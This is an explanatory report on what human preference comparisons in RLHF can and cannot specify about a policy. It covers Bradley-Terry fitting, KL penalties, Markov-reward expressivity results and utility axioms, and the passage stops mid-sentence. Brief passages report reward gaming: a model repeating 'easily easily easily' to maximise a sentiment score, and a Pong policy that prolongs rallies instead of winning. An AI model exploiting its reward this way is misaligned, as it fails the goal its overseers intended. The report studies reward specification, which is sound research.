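# What human preference comparisons can and cannot specify about a policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback

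## How comparisons between behaviours become an objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People choose the better of two examples of the system's behaviour. A second model learns to predict their choices and gives each behaviour a score, and training then changes the system so that its behaviour scores higher. Early applications included simulated robots and video games, and the method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a response to problems that are hard to specify. Developers usually face such a problem when they want "a good answer".

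Comparisons are useful for training behaviours that are easier to recognise than to specify. It is difficult to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for a good backflip, but a person can tell in a few seconds which of two short videos looks more like one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 900 such comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do repeated backflips.

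The people who set up the training want it to produce a particular way of acting, called the target policy. They supply judgements comparing pairs of behaviours. Whether those judgements can identify the target policy depends on how the training procedure uses them.

### States, policies and returns

Lambert introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as turning the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The probability of a trajectory depends on both the policy and how fast the room warms and cools, which the thermostat does not control.

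In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer also writes a reward, here +1 for each step on which the temperature is within two degrees of the target. The discounted return of a trajectory $\tau$ adds up these rewards and gives later ones less weight:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a three-step trajectory that is in range on the first and third steps has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81, and one that is in range on the second and third steps has a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

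For a language model the picture is simpler. The prompt is the starting state, the whole answer counts as a single action, and the policy is the probability of each answer to each prompt. The answer does not usually determine the next prompt, so a trajectory consists of one prompt and one answer, and developers set $\gamma$ to 1. (They can also treat a conversation of several turns as one longer trajectory.)

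### From choices to a reward

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model serves as the reference model, the starting point for later training. They then asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

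To get from pairs to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$. If two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

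Put differently, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people choose one answer over the other. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 0, ln 2 (about 0.69) and ln 4 (about 1.39). The exponentials of these rewards are 1, 2 and 4, and the predicted choices follow directly:

| Pair | Reward difference | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
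| B over A | ln 2 | 2 : 1 | 2/3 |
| C over B | ln 2 | 2 : 1 | 2/3 |
| C over A | ln 4 | 4 : 1 | 4/5 |

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to all three leaves the table unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues used this to shift their rewards so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The model also requires the odds for C over A to equal the odds for B over A multiplied by the odds for C over B. Here that gives 4 to 1, whether or not anyone has compared C with A.

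In practice the choices come first and the rewards have to fit them. Developers do this by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. With a network of parameters $\theta$, a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ in each pair, this amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

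For a single pair, we can find the maximum-likelihood reward difference by hand. Suppose people compare A with B 300 times and choose B 200 times. If $d$ is B's reward minus A's, the log-likelihood is $200\log\sigma(d)+100\log\sigma(-d)$. Its derivative, $200-300\,\sigma(d)$, is zero when $\sigma(d)=2/3$, so $d=\ln 2$, as in the table.

With three pairs, there may be no exact fit. If people choose B over A and C over B two thirds of the time, but C over A only 60% of the time, no set of rewards reproduces all three rates. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit predicts about 59%, 59% and 68%, which understates the two stronger preferences and overstates the weakest. The extreme case is a preference cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted rewards alone don't show whether they match the observed rates exactly or only approximately.

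The reward model is normally a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The same parameters score every answer to every prompt, so the model also scores answers that nobody has compared.

### From the reward to a policy

With a reward model $r_\theta$ in hand, training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

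The subtracted term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers the policy gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

The penalty can outweigh the gain in reward. If the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, it has an expected reward of 0.69 and incurs no penalty. A policy that always answers C has an expected reward of 1.39 and a divergence of ln 3, about 1.10. Its total is 1.28 at $\beta=0.1$, well above the reference model's 0.69, but only 0.29 at $\beta=1$. The optimal policy lies between these two and multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward divided by $\beta$.

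Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to the kind on which the reward model was trained. An earlier experiment suggests that the second reason matters a good deal. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers trained a model without the KL penalty to produce text that an automatic sentiment score would rate highly. The model produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily", with an average score of around +8. When the researchers added a bonus for variety, the output was still gibberish and scored about the same.

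Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty for the same purpose. For their main models, they also added a term to the objective that rewarded assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF had lowered performance on some public benchmarks. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. The training clearly succeeded by their standard, but the trained policy could still differ considerably from any particular target policy.

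### Scoring steps and scoring whole answers

The reward model for the backflip differed from InstructGPT's in a way that matters for what it could represent. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips one to two seconds long, but their network scored each step within the clip separately, from the observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at that moment. The predicted probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 used the sums:

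$$P(\text{clip 1}\succ\text{clip 2})=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)\Big)$$

The sum has no discounting, so the formula implies that people are indifferent to when something happens in the clip. For Atari games, the researchers let the reward at each step depend on the four preceding observations, and they noted that other environments might need a network that takes the whole sequence as input.

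Splitting a judgement about a clip into rewards for individual steps lets the policy run for much longer than any clip people have seen, because each new step still gets its own reward. With 700 human choices, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices.

Language-model training stopped splitting the reward across steps. Stiennon and colleagues gave a reward only for a complete summary, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same for complete answers. This report calls the output of Christiano's network a step reward, which depends only on the latest transition, and the output of the language-model version a trajectory score, which may depend on everything in the answer.

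Consider a wish that a summary mention the deadline exactly once. Suppose the reward for each sentence depends only on that sentence, and a mention of the deadline earns $m$. Two mentions then earn $2m$. If $m$ is positive two mentions beat one, and if it is negative none beats one, so no value of $m$ makes a single mention best. One number for the whole summary has no such trouble. (A step reward could manage it too if the state contained all the text so far, so the restriction depends on what the designer puts into the state.)

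### Human comparisons beside other signals in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert divides the training that follows pretraining into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem. He locates most of the current innovation in verifiable rewards and the reasoning training built on them. Developers also combine these signals. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models trained on preferences for general requests. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems. Even then, the label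 can come from another model, or developers can build pairs automatically, for example by preferring an answer that obeys an instruction to write in lower case over one that ignores it. It is hard to say how many of the comparisons at the leading companies still come from people, because those companies do not publish full recipes. That number has limited bearing on what comparisons can specify, because verdicts from an AI judge can go into the same Bradley-Terry formula. A checking program makes comparisons unnecessary, but it too typically gives each answer a number, and training maximises the average of those numbers.

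### Three standards for "express"

To ask whether a reward can express a goal, one has to settle what counts as success. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treat a reward as a language in which a designer conveys a task to a learner, and they separate several things a designer might want to convey. Three standards follow from their work:

- A reward expresses a target policy if that policy is optimal, with a higher expected return than any other.
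- A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has a higher expected return than every policy outside it. A stricter version also requires all the acceptable policies to tie for the optimum.
- A reward expresses an ordering of policies if their expected returns put them in the intended order, from best to worst.

Abel and colleagues think that specifying only the best policy is not enough. Their example is a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the task is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. That description determines which policy is best, but not whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing still at the start. Most people who set such a task would care about the difference.

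The gap matters when training stops short of the optimum. Suppose people regard C as the best answer, B as tolerable and A as harmful. Rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 4 for A, B and C make "always C" optimal, but so do rewards with A and B swapped, so the two are equally good by the optimal-policy standard. Now suppose training ends at a policy that gives C only 60% of the time. Under the original rewards, the expected reward is 1.11 if the remaining 40% is B and 0.83 if it is A. Under the swapped rewards these values are reversed, so training favours giving the harmful answer for the remaining 40%. The swapped rewards fail both the ordering standard and, if the acceptable set is "always B" and "always C", the acceptable-set standard.

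Training also normally stops short of the best policy, because data and computing time are limited and the KL penalty is designed to keep the policy close to the reference model. As long as $\beta$ is above zero and the reference model sometimes answers A, the policy that maximises the full objective will sometimes answer A too. A reward that is right only about which policy is best therefore gives weak assurance about the policy that training produces.

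### Where a goal can drop out

A target policy can fail to reach the trained model at any of seven links in this chain.

- What people compare. They judge single answers or clips of a second or two, never whole policies. InstructGPT's contractors also had to guess what the author of each prompt wanted, since they were not the users.
- How the procedure interprets a judgment. It takes each choice as noisy evidence that one behaviour has the higher reward. Christiano and colleagues added an assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the plain formula predicts near-certainty for large differences and people go on making mistakes. If people judged by some other criterion than the one the designer had in mind, the network will learn that criterion and still fit the data well.
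- The single scale. Every behaviour gets a place on one line, so any two become comparable. Christiano's raters could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers then left that pair out of the data. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and one reward had to stand for them all.
- The form of the reward. Sums of step rewards rule out some goals that a trajectory score can state, such as the single mention of the deadline.
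- The expectation. A policy that answers A half the time and C half the time has an expected reward of 0.69, exactly that of always answering B. If A is harmful, people may well see a large difference between the two policies, but nobody asked them to compare policies.
- The KL penalty. Two teams with the same reward and different reference models will end up with different policies. In InstructGPT the reference model came from written demonstrations, so the habits of the people who wrote them pull on the final policy even where the comparisons favour something else.
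- The trained network. It learns from a finite sample and then scores everything. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. Correct labels are no guarantee either. In one test on the game Pong, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, and took the labels from the game's own score, so the verdicts matched the true goal. The resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, and kept the ball in play in extremely long, repetitive rallies.

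## What rewards for single steps can express

A step reward cannot depend on what the system did earlier. Abel and colleagues study which tasks this rules out. They assume an environment with finitely many states and actions, known probabilities of moving between states, a discount factor and a start state. They consider only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, and judge each policy by its expected return from the start state.

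### Three kinds of task

A designer can state a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. Either kind of ordering may leave some pairs unranked. Of the three, an ordering of trajectories is closest to what people provide when they compare clips. It can express fairly detailed preferences, for example that the system should safely reach the goal in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty.

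Abel and colleagues' main theorem shows that, for each of the three kinds of task, some environments have tasks that no step reward captures. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate this informally for sets of acceptable policies, as though every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong, because an environment with one state and two actions has only two deterministic policies, and a step reward can make either or both optimal.

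For sets of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues call the stricter standard equal realisation and the looser one range realisation. Equal realisation requires all the acceptable policies to tie for the optimum, while range realisation lets them differ in value. Any reward that meets the equal standard also meets the range standard, but for some tasks rewards can meet only the range standard.

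### Expected return is a weighted sum

The theorem follows from a simple fact about expected return. Write $p^{\pi}_t(s,a)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. We can add up these probabilities over the whole run, giving later steps less weight:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=p^{\pi}_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p^{\pi}_1(s,a)+\gamma^{2}\,p^{\pi}_2(s,a)+\cdots$$

These numbers are the policy's occupancy measure. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. Every visit to the same state and action earns the same reward, so the expected return is

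$$V^{\pi}=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Each policy can be represented as a point with one coordinate for each combination of state and action, and the reward gives each coordinate a weight. Policies of equal value lie on a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line when there are more than two coordinates. A different reward can change the hyperplane's angle, but it cannot make the set of equal-value policies curved.

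A machine starts in state $s_0$ and can take action 1 or action 2 at each step, but either action moves it to the other of its two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$. The policy $\pi_{12}$ takes action 1 in $s_0$ and action 2 in $s_1$, and the other three policies are named the same way. With $\gamma=0.9$, visits to $s_0$ have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or 5.26, and visits to $s_1$ have a total weight of 4.74.

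| Policy | $s_0$, action 1 | $s_0$, action 2 | $s_1$, action 1 | $s_1$, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| $\pi_{12}$ | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| $\pi_{21}$ | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| $\pi_{22}$ | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The four points are the corners of a rectangle, with $\pi_{11}$ opposite $\pi_{22}$ and $\pi_{12}$ opposite $\pi_{21}$.

### The "exclusive or" task

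Suppose the machine should take different actions in the two states, and it doesn't matter which action goes where. The acceptable policies are then $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$. Between them they take each action once in each state, and so do the two unacceptable policies. The sums of their values are therefore equal, whatever the reward:

$$V^{12}+V^{21}=5.26\,[r(s_0,1)+r(s_0,2)]+4.74\,[r(s_1,1)+r(s_1,2)]=V^{11}+V^{22}$$

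If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left-hand sum would be larger than the right-hand one. So no step reward expresses the task, even by the range standard. No straight line separates one pair of the rectangle's opposite corners from the other.

The same obstacle applies to ordering policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a proof that no step reward can rank two policies that mix their actions as equal to each other and above two policies that each repeat one action. A formula in temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "this happens at some point in the run", can express that ordering. But in a deterministic environment, a formula sorts deterministic policies into only two classes, so it cannot give three of them different ranks, which a step reward can do.

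In the alternating machine, the actions don't affect which state comes next. When they do, the two sums can differ, but Abel and colleagues note that rewards for single steps still can't express the task, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor. This follows from a standard result, the policy-improvement theorem. If a policy is not optimal from every state, we can change its action in a single state so that it does better from that state and no worse from any other. Changing one action in $\pi_{12}$ or $\pi_{21}$ always produces $\pi_{11}$ or $\pi_{22}$. So if either acceptable policy can be improved, some unacceptable policy does at least as well. If neither can, both actions are optimal in both states and all four policies tie.

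The rectangle also shows that a reward can sometimes meet the range standard when no reward can meet the equal standard. Suppose only $\pi_{22}$ is unacceptable. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives $\pi_{11}$ a value of 10, $\pi_{12}$ 5.26, $\pi_{21}$ 4.74 and $\pi_{22}$ zero, which meets the range standard. No reward meets the equal standard because the value of $\pi_{22}$ is always $V^{12}+V^{21}-V^{11}$, so if the other three policies have equal values, $\pi_{22}$ has that value too.

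### Which sets of policies pass

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) generalises this picture into a test for the range standard. Some step reward and pass mark separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures equals a weighted average of the unacceptable policies' occupancy measures. The "exclusive or" task fails this test because the centre of the rectangle is the average of either pair of opposite corners.

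For the equal standard, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an exact answer that also covers policies that choose at random. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some step reward if and only if it consists of every policy that chooses only from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. Here "optimal" has to mean optimal from every state, because a policy can do as well as possible from the start and still have a bad plan for a state it never reaches. Giving allowed actions a reward of 0 and all others −1 proves one direction. The other direction holds because all optimal policies agree on the long-run value of each action, so swapping actions between them state by state always produces another optimal policy.

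"Always move in the same direction" fails this test on a grid, because a reward that allows all four directions in every square also allows zigzags. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" also fails, because always playing rock would be just as good. A single deterministic policy always passes, because it allows exactly one action in each state.

A designer who would accept either $\pi_{12}$ or $\pi_{21}$ can therefore pick one and reward it. The system then can't learn whichever is easier, but that is often a small loss. With comparisons, it is less clear who makes the choice. Suppose a language model should use the same units, either metric or imperial, in its answers to two prompts. The two prompts correspond to the two states, so the same identity applies, even though each answer gets one score as a whole. If people judge one answer at a time and are happy with either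 system of units, their comparisons don't train the model to be consistent.

### The same action twice

Orderings of trajectories run into the same arithmetic. Let a system stay in one state for two steps and choose $a$ or $b$ each time, and suppose people want it to do the same thing twice. The possible returns are

$$G(aa)=r_a+\gamma r_a,\quad G(bb)=r_b+\gamma r_b,\quad G(ab)=r_a+\gamma r_b,\quad G(ba)=r_b+\gamma r_a$$

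The returns of $aa$ and $bb$ add up to $(1+\gamma)(r_a+r_b)$, and so do the returns of $ab$ and $ba$, so no values of $r_a$ and $r_b$ can give both $aa$ and $bb$ higher returns than both $ab$ and $ba$. For example, with $r_a=1$, $r_b=0$ and no discounting, the return is 2 for $aa$, 1 for $ab$ and $ba$, and 0 for $bb$.

This failure depends on what the state includes. If the state recorded the previous action, a step reward could be higher when the second action matches the first. Abel and colleagues take the states as given and ask what rewards can express with them. That seems reasonable for a robot whose state is a set of joint angles and velocities, but it means the theorem applies to combinations of rewards and states, and a designer may be able to change either.

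### States that a policy never visits

Abel and colleagues also describe a failure with a different cause. In their example, taking action 2 in the start state $s_0$ keeps the system there. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in $s_0$ and would take action 1 in the other state, $s_1$. A policy that chooses action 2 in both states never reaches $s_1$ either. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure and the same expected return under every reward, so no reward can make only one of them acceptable.

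Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, call this the "steady state" type of counterexample and object that such preferences "have bearing on impossible outcomes". They treat goals as preferences about what happens, so two policies that produce the same histories with the same probabilities must be equally good. They don't raise this objection to the "exclusive or" task, because its policies produce different histories. They show that a step reward can represent a preference only if the preference satisfies certain axioms, and the "exclusive or" task breaks one of them.

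The objection is convincing when goals come from comparisons, because people who watch the two policies from the start state see identical behaviour and have nothing to compare. A designer might still care about the difference, because a system should have a sensible plan for an emergency even if none occurs during training. That designer should require good performance from every state, not just high expected return from the start state. A step reward can then express the single acceptable policy by rewarding the right action in $s_1$ as well. Abel and colleagues point out that no step reward can express the "exclusive or" task even under this test, so the difficulty there does not come from unvisited states.

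### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Linearity also makes it fairly easy to check whether a given task has a suitable reward. For an ordering of policies, the procedure computes the occupancy measure of each policy and treats the rewards $r(s,a)$ as unknowns. The demand that policy $A$ beat policy $B$ becomes

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho^{A}(s,a)\;\ge\;\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho^{B}(s,a)+\varepsilon$$

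A linear program finds rewards that make the margin $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. Without this margin, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy all the inequalities. If the largest margin is positive, the program returns those rewards; otherwise, no step reward expresses the ordering. The same method works for orderings of trajectories, with the discounted steps of each trajectory in place of the occupancy measure.

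A set of acceptable policies is harder to handle because there can be very many unacceptable ones. With 20 states and 3 actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues avoid checking every unacceptable policy by checking only the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. In this example, each acceptable policy has at most 40 of these.

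Comparing acceptable policies with those on the fringe is enough, again because of policy improvement. Suppose every acceptable policy beats every policy on the fringe. Improving an acceptable policy one action at a time leads to an optimal policy. The path never reaches the fringe, because every policy there is worse, so the optimal policy it reaches is acceptable. Now improve any unacceptable policy in the same way until it is as good as that optimal policy. The path must enter the acceptable set at some point, and the last policy before it does is on the fringe. The starting policy is no better than that one, so it is worse than every acceptable policy.

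For the "exclusive or" task, the fringe is $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$. Under the equal standard, the program requires $V^{12}=V^{21}$, $V^{11}+\varepsilon\le V^{12}$ and $V^{22}+\varepsilon\le V^{12}$. Adding the two inequalities and using $V^{12}=V^{21}$ gives $V^{11}+V^{22}+2\varepsilon\le V^{12}+V^{21}$. Since the two sums are equal, $\varepsilon$ cannot be positive, and the program correctly finds no reward.

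These procedures run in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, if the rewards can take any value. For orderings of policies, Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the rewards must come from a finite list such as 0 and 1, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. The designer must also know the environment and list the policies or trajectories concerned, and a full ordering of policies can itself be exponentially long.

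A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. In one of their examples, action 1 keeps the system in its current state and action 2 moves it to the other, and a second environment reverses the two effects. The task is to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. A reward that depends only on the state can express this task in either environment, by favouring the state where the system should stay. The two environments need opposite rewards, so no single reward of this kind works in both. (A reward that also depends on the action would solve this particular case.)

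### Two experiments

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, usually with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the procedure on each. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

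In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Clearly more sets were expressible under the range standard than under the equal standard. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The fringe argument suggests a reason. A set is expressible only if each of its policies can be turned into any other by changing one action at a time without leaving the set. With four states and three actions, only 8 of the 80 alternatives to a given policy differ from it in a single state, so a few scattered policies are unlikely to be connected in this way.

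It is hard to generalize from these results to the tasks people actually set, because random sets of policies have no common purpose, whereas the policies a person would accept tend to have something in common. The researchers also caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

The other experiment used the procedure to design a reward for the grid with a goal square and a fire square, where moves went sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they aimed at right angles to the direction of progress and relied on slips to move forward. A standard learning algorithm, run 50 times for 250 short episodes each, quickly found one of these policies under the designed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that differed slightly from the acceptable ones. The speed is unsurprising,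 since the designers had to know the acceptable policies in full to construct the reward. The mismatch is more interesting, because +1 and −1 seem like an obvious way to state the task, yet they favour different behaviour near the fire.

### When a step reward cannot fit the comparisons

Developers who learn a reward from clips do not normally run this kind of check. Christiano and colleagues say that preferences are "generated by" a step reward if people always prefer the clip whose rewards have the larger sum. *SP3O* (2026) still describes the summed reward of a clip as the basis of most preference models in this area. But maximum likelihood always produces an answer, whether or not any step reward generates the preferences.

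Suppose people watch two-step clips of the alternating machine, starting in $s_0$, and always prefer a clip with two different actions to one with a repeated action. If they see equal numbers of all four pairings, each comparison that pushes a reward up is matched by one that pushes it down. The best fit therefore gives both actions the same reward in each state. It predicts every choice at 50%, no better than chance, and training on this reward does not favor any policy.

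With unequal numbers the result is worse. Suppose that in 300 comparisons the losing clip repeats action 1, and in 100 it repeats action 2, with each of the two acceptable clips winning half the time in both groups. The likelihood now separates into one part for each state. In each state, 150 comparisons favour action 2 and 50 favour action 1, so the best fit gives action 2 an advantage of ln 3, or 1.10:

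| Clip | Fitted score | What people think of it |
|---|---|---|
| action 1, action 1 | 0 | unacceptable |
| action 1, action 2 | 1.10 | acceptable |
| action 2, action 1 | 1.10 | acceptable |
| action 2, action 2 | 2.20 | unacceptable |

The model ranks 300 of the 400 pairs correctly, and this 75% accuracy would not raise suspicion, since InstructGPT's reward models achieved 72.4%. But the policy with the highest score is $\pi_{22}$, which people rejected every time they saw it. It scores highest because the data contained more rejections of $\pi_{11}$. Every judgement was correct and consistent, and more data in the same proportions would give the same result. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes would not fix the problem either. Raters would reject $\pi_{22}$ more often, so the advantage of action 2 would shrink to zero. Action 1 would then gain the advantage, making $\pi_{11}$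 the highest-scoring policy.

How much this matters depends on the task. If people wanted the same action twice, the same comparisons with the verdicts reversed would give action 1 the higher reward. The model would still rank one acceptable clip last, but the clip it ranked first would be acceptable. A step reward that cannot fit the ordering may therefore still produce a good policy, and a developer cannot tell from the accuracy figure whether it will.

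*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) includes a task in which a treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. A network that scored each step separately predicted the total return of a trajectory with a mean squared error of 7.76, while three networks with a memory of earlier steps had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. A program computed the exact returns used as labels, so human error cannot explain the gap. However, the labels were not comparisons, and the researchers designed the task to need memory.

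The evidence from real human preferences is more mixed. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) compares reward models trained on the same human choices between clips. On four maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, policies averaged 20.2 when trained with a step-reward model and 24.3 with a simple memory-based model. The paper's own model, which also learns how much weight to give each moment, reached 49.4. On robot-arm tasks the differences were small, and the step-reward model scored higher than the simple memory-based one, 72.8 to 68.7.

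A step reward can express the goal in these maze tasks. Policies trained on the benchmark's own reward, which is a step reward, scored 58.8, higher than with any of the three learned models. The step-reward model did not recover a reward this good from people's choices, possibly because people did not judge the clips by adding up the merits of single steps. More generally, Skalse and Abate point out that most algorithms for learning rewards assume a step reward, and that this assumption is wrong in many situations.

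## Scores that depend on the whole history

A trajectory score can represent the "same action twice" task by giving *aa* and *bb* a score of 1 and *ab* and *ba* a score of 0, because it does not have to be built from separate values for $a$ and $b$. It can also reproduce any complete and consistent ranking of a finite list of trajectories by giving the worst trajectory 0, the next worst 1, and so on.

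Training needs more than a ranking because it compares policies by their average score. Suppose a robot carries cups across a room and sometimes drops one when it hurries. Everyone ranks a quick delivery above a slow one and a slow delivery above a broken cup. That ranking does not settle whether the robot should hurry if hurrying breaks one cup in twenty.

### Four axioms about lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, and in a given environment every policy produces one. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences between lotteries amount to comparing averages of a single number. Applied to histories, their theorem has four axioms:

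- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the person likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $B$ at least as much as $C$, then they like $A$ at least as much as $C$.
- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
- Independence: mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

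In the usual argument for independence, a coin decides whether the person gets the third lottery or their choice of $A$ or $B$. If it lands heads, they get the third lottery whichever they chose. Their choice matters only if it lands tails, and then it is between $A$ and $B$.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility $u(h)$ for each history $h$ such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher average utility. The utilities are unique except that we can add a constant to all of them or multiply them all by a positive number.

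Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to find these numbers from break-even points. In the robot example, a quick delivery has a utility of 1 and a broken cup has a utility of 0. If a designer is indifferent between a guaranteed slow delivery and a 90% chance of a quick one with a 10% chance of breakage, a slow delivery has a utility of 0.9. If hurrying breaks one cup in twenty, its average utility is 0.95, so the robot should hurry. If the break-even point were 99% instead, a slow delivery would have a utility of 0.99 and the robot should go slowly.

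If the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms, a trajectory score can express the whole ordering of policies, not only the best one. The designer also doesn't need to know how the environment works, because each history has its own utility and the environment only determines how likely each history is. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes this as an advantage, particularly when the environment is complex or unknown.

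### Turning the score into rewards

We can turn any such utility into a reward for each step, as long as the reward may depend on everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition $t$ after a history $h$ as the change in utility when $t$ is added:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

If the reward at each step is the change in the history's utility, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total reward over a run is the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. For example, suppose a summary should mention the deadline exactly once, so its utility is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The first mention then gets a reward of +1, the second gets −1, and any further mentions get 0.

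Rewards that depend on the whole history can represent any goal that satisfies the four axioms. Bowling and colleagues call this result trivial and point out that computing such a reward can require a complete memory of the past. It is harder to determine when the reward can be computed without that memory.

### The fifth axiom

They answer with an axiom about how strongly people prefer one future to another. Preferences between lotteries can express these strengths without assuming numbers from the start. If a person prefers $A$ to $B$ as strongly as $C$ to $D$, then $u(A)-u(B)=u(C)-u(D)$. Rearranging gives $u(A)+u(D)=u(B)+u(C)$, so the person is indifferent between a coin flip over $A$ and $D$ and a coin flip over $B$ and $C$. Lotteries with uneven odds can express other ratios, such as one preference being half as strong as another.

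The axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, uses this to compare two futures with and without an extra transition at the start. For every transition $t$ there must be a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

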